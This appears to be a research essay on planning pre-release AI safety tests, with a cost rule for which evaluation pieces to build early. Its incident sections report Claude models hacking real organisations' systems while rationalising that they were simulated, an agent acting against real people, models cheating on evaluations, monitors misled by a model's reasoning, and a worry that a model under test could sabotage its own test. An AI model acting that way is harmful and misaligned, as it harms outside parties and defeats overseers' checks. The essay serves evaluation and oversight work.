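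The decision rule can also turn out to be wrong, so the protocol needs a procedure for changing it. The group and the developer could agree that either side may propose a stricter rule at any time, but that a looser rule applies only from the next model onwards unless the other side accepts it. Under this clause, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but it would have had to persuade the other side first or meet the old standard for Claude Opus 4.

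## Test environments, computing power and the coding model itself

A group with a good protocol still needs somewhere safe to run the model. Mistakes in the isolated test environment are worse than mistakes elsewhere because the group can't undo their effects. The group can fix a bug in the grader and score the transcripts again, but if the model gets out and damages somebody else's computers, fixing the environment doesn't repair them.

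### When isolation fails

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth case. In all four, the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a machine in a fictional scenario. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the test environment, which an outside company had built, left the connection open.

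The false instruction probably made things worse, because the models could mistake signs of the real internet for part of the simulation. One model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a complete replica. It stopped its attack once it realised its mistake. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because its name was similar to the fictional target's.

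Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment.

The investigation took a lot of work. Anthropic's first search used an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which the model had internet access. Staff found the fourth case in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. METR agreed to investigate for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

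A small safety group couldn't do anything similar, and it might also lose access to new models. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its pre-release models without safeguards against hacking.

Giving agents internet access on purpose can also cause problems. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its own tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was Claude Mythos 5, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. On 1 October, eight weeks after reporting the incident, AISI described security changes to its test environment, some of which it had not yet finished.

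A sandbox that contains an agent can still reveal too much to it. In April AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. In the cheating experiment, a model that could do this would know it was in a test.

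Coding agents can help to find such gaps before the new model arrives. AISI used leading models to search its cloud platform for configuration mistakes, and the methods that required more human effort gave more conclusive results. A safety group could tell an older model to try to connect to systems outside the test environment, then have someone who did not build the environment read the network logs. The instructions for the real test should be true and list the systems the model may touch, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did.

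### Five months for one test range

Some test environments take months to build. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI's hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a planted weakness for the model to find, but Zero Energy has none.

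AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the range from 10 to 13 November. A group that started building when the model arrived would have been about five months late.

The model succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. Done one after another, the runs would take more than a week, so AISI must have had several running at once. At a median of $168 per run, the model cost about $2,000 to use, presumably far less than five months of specialists' time.

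The range was saturated the first time AISI used it. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer. The two stronger models still differ in the time and money they need to solve it, with GPT-6 Astra taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also announced plans to test other companies' models.

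AISI's cyber range had a configuration error despite five months of work and an outside review. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The runs therefore provide little evidence about the outer part of the attack, although AISI still concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Comparing the systems reachable from the starting point with the design could have revealed the error.

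An environment built before the model is ready also goes out of date. The security updates on Zero Energy's machines dated from before September, so they were at least two months old when the test began. A group can leave tasks such as security updates until shortly before the test, but it then has to repeat the isolation checks.

The cheating experiment needs a much simpler environment, in which a model can edit files and run tests. The group can start from existing tools, since AISI published a sandbox toolkit in 2025 and released more of its research software in June 2026.

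### Budgets and queues

A group may have to wait for computing power even if it has the money. The protocol for the cheating experiment requires 900 runs each for the new model and the previous one, or 1,800 in total. If each run takes an hour and the developer allows 20 at a time, all the runs take 90 hours, a little under four days. If the developer allows only five at a time, they take 15 days, longer than a window of ten business days. The group should therefore agree with the developer beforehand on how many runs it can do at once.

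The cost depends on the length of the tasks. At $2 a run, 1,800 runs cost $3,600. At $168 a run, which is typical for Zero Energy, they would cost about $300,000, and few groups can get that much approved within a week.

Using less computing can also change the result. AISI found that agents' measured capability changes when testers raise the agents' computing limit, so a low limit can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. A group could use it if the protocol fixed the required precision in advance. Stopping at a preset precision distorts a result much less than stopping as soon as a difference looks significant.

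Ajeya Cotra discussed the same problem on a larger scale in her interview with 80,000 Hours. The leading companies say that AI will do much of their safety work in crunch time, but she noted that they give no figures for how much. She thought the most likely way for the plan to fail was that the companies would never switch their AI labour to safety work. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might put the equivalent of only 100 on safety.

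One reason is pressure from competitors, and another is that large corporations find it hard to change suddenly. Cotra therefore hoped that companies would gradually raise the share of computing power that goes to safety, so that the final jump would be small. She also wanted to know how they divided human labour, AI labour and fine-tuning between safety and capabilities. She doubted that a legal quota would work without very expert regulators, because somebody would have to decide what counted as safety research.

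Funders face a similar change. Cotra said more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries, and she thought most of the money might have to go to AI labour within a few years. She suggested accounting for AI spending separately so that the funder could see whether its share was rising as fast as AI's abilities. She also wanted grantees to repeatedly test which parts of their work AI could do.

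Cotra's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, imagined a funder hesitating for a long time because it feared spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra agreed that this could easily happen. She worried most about a case in which AI became excellent at technical safety research but remained poor at grantmaking. The funder's own staff would then see little change in their daily work just when they needed to spend quickly.

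The price of computing power might also soar in crunch time. A funder could protect itself by owning shares that rise with demand for AI, or by owning chips that it rents out until it needs them. A funder with its own chips would still need a developer's permission to run the latest model on them.

### Will the best coding agent be available?

Building on demand works only if a good coding agent is available during the window, and developers have already restricted access to strong models. In spring 2026 Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that technology vendors could use it through a programme to find and fix flaws. Access can differ even within a government. Axios reported that the US National Security Agency could use one restricted model while the civilian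 cybersecurity agency could not.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Customers may therefore have to use an older model for some time.

A developer can also interrupt the test. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. A pause that long would use up most of a ten-business-day window, and an outside group could only ask for an extension. The access agreement should therefore count only the days on which the model is available.

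Commenters on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* disagreed about whether outsiders would keep access to models, and their reasons were partly economic. The one who expected access to continue thought that developing models and using them were different skills, so it would make economic sense for developers to keep selling access.

Another commenter listed reasons why several companies might stop at about the same point. A model that was very good at hacking could bring lawsuits and political pressure. If a model could easily run a profitable business, its developer might earn more by keeping it and starting such businesses itself. Companies might also sell only to large, vetted customers who could pay very high prices.

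The first of these reasons resembles what happened with Mythos Preview. But OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking and still released it in November with safeguards, so one company's restrictions have not kept such models off the market.

The same commenter also warned that a short delay could matter more as progress speeds up. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model three months behind the best can do tasks a little over half as long. If they double every 1.8 months, it can do tasks only about a third as long. The commenter proposed that a company friendly to safety research arrange early access and pass it on to trusted researchers. The arrangement would have to be in place before the models became scarce.

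One worry is that developers would keep most of the computing power for themselves, but the optimist doubted that computing power would limit safety research at all. The optimist may be right about theoretical work, but the cheating experiment alone needs 1,800 runs.

### Can the model under test build its own test?

During the window, the strongest coding agent a group can use may be the same model the group is meant to test. Having that model write the whole pipeline would be quick, but the result would be hard to trust.

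A grader written by the model might share the model's blind spots. If the model treats recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers as a legitimate solution, it may write a grader that accepts this. It would also have access to the contents of the hidden tests if it could read its earlier files.

A misaligned model might deliberately weaken the test. Cotra argued that such a model would have reasons to undermine alignment research and any other work that made people harder to overpower. AISI already tests recent models for willingness to sabotage safety research. It also found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, which is a reason for caution even if nobody suspects deliberate sabotage.

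The Mythos 5 incident shows how a model can mislead a checker without obviously trying to. Anthropic ran its new monitors on the incident transcripts. The monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness missed the incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

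Questioning the model afterwards also helped little. Mythos 5 answered inconsistently and was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they said. Likewise, a group should judge a model's code by running it on cases with known answers, and ignore the model's explanation of why the code is sound.

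Cotra described a choice between checking everything, which slows the work down, and trusting the AI, which gives it power. She was fairly optimistic that control techniques could get useful work out of early systems that people did not fully trust. In the cheating experiment, the group can avoid most of the problem by having the model under test make charts or format the report while a different model writes the tasks, the grader, the environment and the code that computes the rate.

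### Falling back on a weaker agent

The obvious substitute is an older model that people have studied for longer, like the trusted models Greenblatt would use as monitors. METR's November pilot, in which people worked 1.8 times as fast with a newer model, gives a rough idea of how much slower the work might be with an older one.

The other substitute is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 AISI found that the best of these trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that this finding did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps. In October Epoch AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months. On general benchmarks, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open model about three months behind in December.

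The table shows what this means for a group running the earlier 20-day experiment, which has ten days of coding and ten of other work. It assumes that the newest agent makes coding ten times faster. For the open model, it uses a gap of six and a half months and Paleka's rule that coding time halves every year. For the older closed model, it uses METR's factor of 1.8.

| Who writes the code | Coding | Whole experiment |
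|---|---|---|
| Newest agent | 1 day | 11 days |
| Open-weight model | About 1.5 days | About 11.5 days |
| Older closed model | 1.8 days | 11.8 days |
| People without AI | 10 days | 20 days |

Using a weaker agent adds less than a day here, because coding is no longer the slow part. That is a small delay for a group worried about sabotage. However, the estimate covers only speed, and an older agent also makes more mistakes. The AWS study showed how much prepared skills can help, so a group that relies on a weaker agent needs its templates and library guides even more. It should also allow a day or two for a failed first attempt.

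No company can withdraw a copy of an open-weight model that the group has already downloaded, and the model can run inside the isolated environment without connecting to a developer's servers. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that open-weight models are much cheaper to run than closed ones. However, the safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass, and the group has to obtain suitable machines and set up the model on them, which could take up much of a short window.

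To learn how much time its own work would take with the fallback model, a group can have that model rebuild an old harness during a quiet week. If the rebuild takes three days, the group knows how much time to keep free in the window, or which parts of the harness to write beforehand.

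## Deciding what to build now

A group can calculate, piece by piece, what to build before the next model arrives:

1. List every piece the experiment needs.
2. For each piece, estimate C, the days of coding it would take without AI, and L, the days that agents cannot shorten.
3. Calculate whether building it now is cheaper than building it on demand.
4. Write a specification for every piece that can wait.
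5. Rehearse the experiment on each new public model, record the real times, and repeat the calculation with them.

L covers reading transcripts, waiting for another organisation to reply, checking that the test environment is sealed, and deciding what to measure. Agents are still bad at the last of these, as METR's test of AI-designed evaluations showed. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

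### Deriving the rule

The calculation needs seven more quantities:

- s0 is how many times faster agents make coding now, and s is the same figure when the group needs the piece.
- M is the upkeep, in days, between finishing the piece and needing it.
- A is the number of days it takes to adapt a finished piece to the new model.
- q is the chance that the finished piece still fits.
- w is the cost of a working day, and v is the cost of a day's delay in the test window.

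If the group waits, the piece takes

D = C/s + L

days of the test window. Each of those days costs a day's work and a day's delay, so waiting costs D(v + w).

If the group builds the piece in advance, it pays w(C/s0 + L + M) before the window opens. With probability q the piece still fits, and adapting it takes A days. Otherwise the group has to start again and needs D days after all. The expected cost of building early is therefore

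w(C/s0 + L + M) + qA(v + w) + (1 − q)D(v + w)

Building early is cheaper when this is less than D(v + w), which simplifies to

q(D − A)(v + w) > w(C/s0 + L + M)

The left side is what the group can expect to save during the window, and the right side is what it spends now. If the piece is already useful, the group subtracts the value of that use from the right side.

Programmers have argued about the same trade-off for decades under the name "yagni", short for "you aren't gonna need it". In *Yagni*, Fowler (2015) imagines a startup that sells shipping insurance. While building its pricing for storm damage, it also builds the pricing for piracy, which it won't need for six months. The extra work delays the launch of storm insurance by two months. The unused code then makes the rest of the program harder to change, which might add a couple more weeks of work, and the team may find that it built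 the feature wrongly.

The extra weeks correspond to M and the repairs to A. The late storm insurance belongs in w, because a day spent on a future piece can't be spent on something else. If a researcher has a very good project waiting, w is much higher than a day's salary.

The group should wait in two cases, whatever the other numbers are. If D is smaller than A, writing the piece again takes less time than adapting the old one, so the left side is negative. If v is zero and agents are not getting slower, D is at most C/s0 + L, so building now can never save more time than it takes. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* covers this second case, where nobody will use the results until long after the better technology arrives.

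### A harness and a human baseline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that w = 1, so that all costs are in working days, and that v = 10, s0 = 3, s = 20 and A = 2. A group could arrive at v = 10 by deciding that a ten-day test is worth 100 working days to it, so losing one day of it means losing about ten working days of value.

A large harness has C = 60, L = 1, M = 5 and q = 0.5. Building it on demand takes 60/20 + 1 = 4 days.

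- Saving: 0.5 × (4 − 2) × 11 = 11
- Cost now: 60/3 + 1 + 5 = 26

The group should wait.

A human baseline with C = 10, L = 40, M = 2 and q = 0.6 takes 10/20 + 40 = 40.5 days.

- Saving: 0.6 × (40.5 − 2) × 11 ≈ 254
- Cost now: 10/3 + 40 + 2 ≈ 45

The group should build it now. The figure of 254 is too high if the developer won't hold a ten-day window open for eight weeks, because the group would then go without the baseline. If the group can lose at most the ten days, the saving is 0.6 × 8 × 11 ≈ 53, which is still a little more than 45.

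Changing one number at a time shows how firm each decision is:

| Number changed | Harness: build now if | Human baseline: wait if |
|---|---|---|
| v, cost of a day's delay | above 25 | below about 1 |
| s, coding speedup at the time of need | below about 10.5 | never |
| q, chance that it still fits | never | below about 0.11 |

If coding gets no faster and s stays at 3, the harness takes 21 days to build on demand. The saving from building it now rises to 0.5 × 19 × 11 = 104.5 against the same 26, so the group should build it now. If coding does get faster, as assumed earlier, even certainty that the harness will still fit would raise the saving only to 22, which is below 26. No value of s changes the decision on the baseline, because nearly all of its time is L.

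A higher s0 also matters, because agents then speed up coding done now as well as coding done later. If agents already make coding ten times faster, the harness takes only 6 + 1 + 5 = 12 days now and saves 11, so the two choices are almost equal.

Kent Beck, the programmer who coined the phrase "yagni", thinks groups should not build everything early, even when code is nearly free. He published *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, an explanation that he had an AI model write for other models. It argues that the effort of typing was never the reason to wait. Code written ahead of need commits a team to a guess, and the team understands it less if a machine wrote it. The formula also supports waiting to build the harness. If s0 and s are both enormous, C drops out and D shrinks to L, which is one day. That is less than the two days it takes to adapt an old harness, so the group should wait.

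Beck's argument is weaker for the baseline. Beck warns that the claim "it will be expensive to add later" is only a prediction, but the time people need to work through 300 attempts is easy to predict.

### Why people disagree about timing

Much of the dispute between building early and waiting comes down to different guesses about v, s and q.

People who expect a crunch time tend to have a very high v. If a day's delay costs a lab a billion dollars, v is so large that the lab should build in advance anything that takes longer to make than to adapt. The reader who thought that good research now is worth as much per day as research in crunch time in effect set v to zero. On that view, a group should spend its time on good research and build no infrastructure early for its own sake. A small group outside the labs is probably somewhere in between, because if its result is late, it loses influence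 over one release but nobody loses a billion dollars.

s depends on how long the group has to wait for the model. If coding time halves every year, s rises from 3 to 10.5, where the harness decision changes, in about 22 months, and reaches 20 in almost three years. If coding time falls by 70% every six months, s reaches 10.5 in a little over six months. So if a group's agents really make coding only three times faster today, and it expects its next test in three months, it should build the harness now on either estimate.

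The present value is also uncertain. Kwa found that the same growth in code at Anthropic was compatible with coding speedups from about 4 to 23, so the company could be on either side of the line. The value of s may also be lower in safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and rely more on engineering than on new insights. Its author spent about a week on the question and describes the model behind the forecast as highly uncertain. Naam reports that the length of real tasks that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied.

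But forecasts have also been too low. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected AI to substantially speed up progress at Anthropic before it measured a doubling. A group should therefore do the calculation with both a low and a high s, and trust the answer only if both lead to the same decision.

Waiting for better agents rarely gets a piece finished sooner, however. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, made this point about computers in a playful paper from 1999. If a calculation takes N months on today's machines, and machines double in speed every h months, then someone who waits x months before buying one finishes after

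x + N × 2^(−x/h)

months. Waiting brings the finish forward only if N is greater than h/ln 2. With h = 18, that is 26 months. For coding time that halves every year, the limit is about 17 months, and for a fall of 70% in six months it is about five. The harness takes 21 working days at today's speed, well below either limit. By waiting, the group gets the same harness later for less work, which is a good bargain only if nobody needs it in the meantime.

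Fowler cites an analysis of features at Microsoft, which found that only a third improved the measures they were meant to improve, even after careful planning. Software features are different from test harnesses, so a third is only a rough guide to q, but it is a useful correction for people who believe they will need everything they build. If q is a third, the harness saves about 7 days instead of 11, and the human baseline still saves 141.

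METR's time horizons are a closer case. After changing its tasks and harness, METR combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models and got a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. Some of the old results were still usable after the old harness had stopped being suitable, which suggests giving baselines a higher q than code.

### The cheating experiment, piece by piece

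The table applies the rule to the whole experiment, using the same v, w, s0, s and A as before. The estimates of L follow from earlier examples. Labelling, for instance, takes 15 days because two readers need about two and a half weeks each and then have to discuss their disagreements. The other inputs are guesses that a group should replace with its own.

| Piece | C | L | M | q | Saving | Cost now | Decision |
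|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 60 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 11 | 26 | Wait |
| Experiment pipeline | 30 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 14 | Wait |
| Grader with hidden tests | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 11 | Wait |
| Task set | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 9 | 12 | Wait |
| AI judge | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | −2 | 5 | Wait |
| Protocol: prompts and known kinds of cheating | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | Wait |
| Isolated test environment | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0.7 | 69 | 21 | Build now |
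| Baseline from earlier models | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.6 | 53 | 13 | Build now |
| Human-labelled transcripts | 2 | 15 | 1 | 0.6 | 86 | 17 | Build now |
| Human baseline | 10 | 40 | 2 | 0.6 | 254 | 45 | Build now |
| Protocol: question, threshold and who decides | 1 | 30 | 1 | 0.8 | 247 | 31 | Build now |
| Access agreement and computing power | 0 | 30 | 1 | 0.7 | 216 | 31 | Build now |

The decision on the task set is the closest, and a v of 14 would be enough to change it. The AI judge has a negative saving because adapting an old one takes two days, while building a new one takes a day and a half once the labels exist.

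Both baselines need a harness, which the group is supposed to leave for later. The group can instead build a small core now that holds constant everything the model or the programmer sees: the instructions, the tools, the number of tries and the format of the log. If the core would take nine days to code by hand, it takes about five days now, including a day of checks and a day of upkeep. The group can't collect a human baseline without it, and that baseline is worth 254 − 45 = 209 days, so the core is worth building now. The tools for viewing transcripts, running many attempts at once and making charts can wait.

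Fowler suggests a similar test for software, in which developers imagine the changes they would have to make later if they didn't build a feature now. Often they conclude that adding the feature later wouldn't be much harder, and sometimes they find a small step that makes the later work much easier. His example is keeping a program's error messages in one table, which simplifies translating them later. For the harness, the equivalent is saving full transcripts from the start.

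### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes there is only one piece to build. Together, the six pieces marked "wait" need about 17 days, which one researcher can't fit into a ten-day window. Building them in advance has an expected saving of only about two and a half days in total, because each finished piece may not fit, and takes two days to adapt even if it does.

Ten of the 17 days are L, so faster agents would not solve the problem either. The group can put more people on the work, drop a piece, or do part of the L in advance by writing specifications. Suppose six specifications take six days to write and would cut the ten days to five. Even with a 50% chance that they still apply, the expected saving is 0.5 × 5 × 11 = 27.5. A specification is worth writing early even when the code is not, because it contains the decisions, which agents can't speed up.

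**Failures with a common cause.** If four finished pieces each have a 40% chance of not fitting, and the chances are independent, all four fail only about 3% of the time. If they would all fail for the same reason, such as a new model that uses tools in a way nobody planned for, the chance is 40%. The average saving per piece is the same in both cases, but a group can make up for one failed piece in a ten-day window and probably not for four.

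The postponed pieces also share a point of failure because they all depend on the coding agent. If the group loses access to it and has to work at today's speed, the six pieces take 57 days instead of 17. With an open-weight model that takes one and a half times as long to code as the best agent, they take about 21 days. Setting up that model would be worth five working days even if the chance of losing the agent is only a few per cent.

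People gain skills by building things, but the rule counts this only if somebody adds it as a present use. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, contrasts two models of how much those skills matter. In the additive model, people do some of the safety research and AI does the rest, so what people do now matters little once AI does most of it. In the multiplicative model, people direct the AI, and its output depends on how well they understand the subject, so experience gained now is worth perhaps ten times as much later.

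One reader of the post supported the multiplicative view, having found language models useful only for questions the reader could almost answer already. Another doubted that supervision would be the bottleneck for long, and thought it would help more to develop ways of overseeing AI, such as monitoring, because everyone's research would benefit.

In the harness example, the skills would have to be worth 15 working days, the difference between 26 and 11. That seems possible if a new researcher writes much of the code, but much less likely if an agent writes it while the researcher does something else. Labelling transcripts probably teaches more, since the people reading them learn what cheating looks like.

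A group that waits can still build later, when it will know more about the next model, but it can't get back working days it has already spent building. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) shows that when the future is uncertain, it is a mistake to make an irreversible investment as soon as the benefits exceed the costs. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs, and greater uncertainty about the benefits usually raises that threshold.

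By that standard, the group should build a piece only if it saves perhaps twice the time it takes. All six pieces marked "build now" save more than three times the time they take. But if the group can lose no more than the ten-day window, the human baseline saves only 53 days for 45 days of work, and uncertainty about whether the problems will soon be too easy could justify delaying it.

But McDonald and Siegel assumed an opportunity that never expires. When an opportunity has a final date, the option to wait is worth nothing on that date, and the simple comparison applies again. The human baseline takes about nine weeks to build and check. If the group expects a model in three months, it has a few weeks to learn more before starting. If it expects one in two months, it is already too late to finish the baseline in time.

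### Rehearsals

In a rehearsal, the group runs the experiment on a publicly available model, with the same deadline as in a real test. The group builds some of the postponed pieces from their specifications, adapts the finished ones and writes up a result.

Rebuilding everything for each major release would take too long, since the harness alone takes 21 days at today's speed. The group can instead run the core harness and the finished pieces on each release, and build one postponed piece. Even this may be too much for a small team. METR has a ready-made task suite and still warns that its limited capacity may force it to measure new models late or skip them. A group that can't rehearse on every model should choose those that differ most from the ones it knows, because they are the most likely to break something.

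For each piece, the group records when work started, when the piece first passed its known-answer cases, how many hours people spent on it and what they had to change since the last model. These records should come from logs made at the time, since METR (2026) found its task times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. The group needs both the hours a researcher spends and the days that pass, because the cost w applies to the hours and v to the days, and the two can differ a lot when three agents work in parallel.

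After a few rehearsals, the group can replace most of its guesses:

- A is the time it took to get a finished piece working on the new model.
- M is the time people spent on upkeep between rehearsals.
- For q, the group can add one to the number of times the piece still fitted and divide by the number of rehearsals plus two. If a piece fitted in three rehearsals out of four, this gives 4/6, or about 0.67. The added numbers keep the group from concluding that a piece will always fit because it has done so twice.
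- For s, the group has each new coding agent build the same small piece from the same specification. If the coding took four days in spring and two in autumn, the speedup has doubled. The agent must not see the earlier versions, or it may simply copy them.

A rehearsal also changes the calculation for the pieces it produces. The days of building are already spent, so the group only has to decide whether a piece is worth its upkeep:

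q(D − A)(v + w) > wM

The harness saves 11 days and takes five days of upkeep, so it is worth keeping if a rehearsal has produced one, even though it was not worth building just for the next test. The same is true of the grader and the task set, which take two days of upkeep each. The pipeline saves slightly less time than its upkeep takes, and the judge saves none, so the group can throw both away and keep their specifications. The transcripts and scores from the rehearsal become part of the baseline for the next model.

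Organisations can rehearse agreements in the same way. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was a pilot of this kind. It covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in use, so no launch depended on the outcome. A group that tests models before release could ask a developer for a trial with an older model, using the accounts, limits and isolated machines it would get in a real test. A rehearsal on the public service can't show whether those arrangements work.
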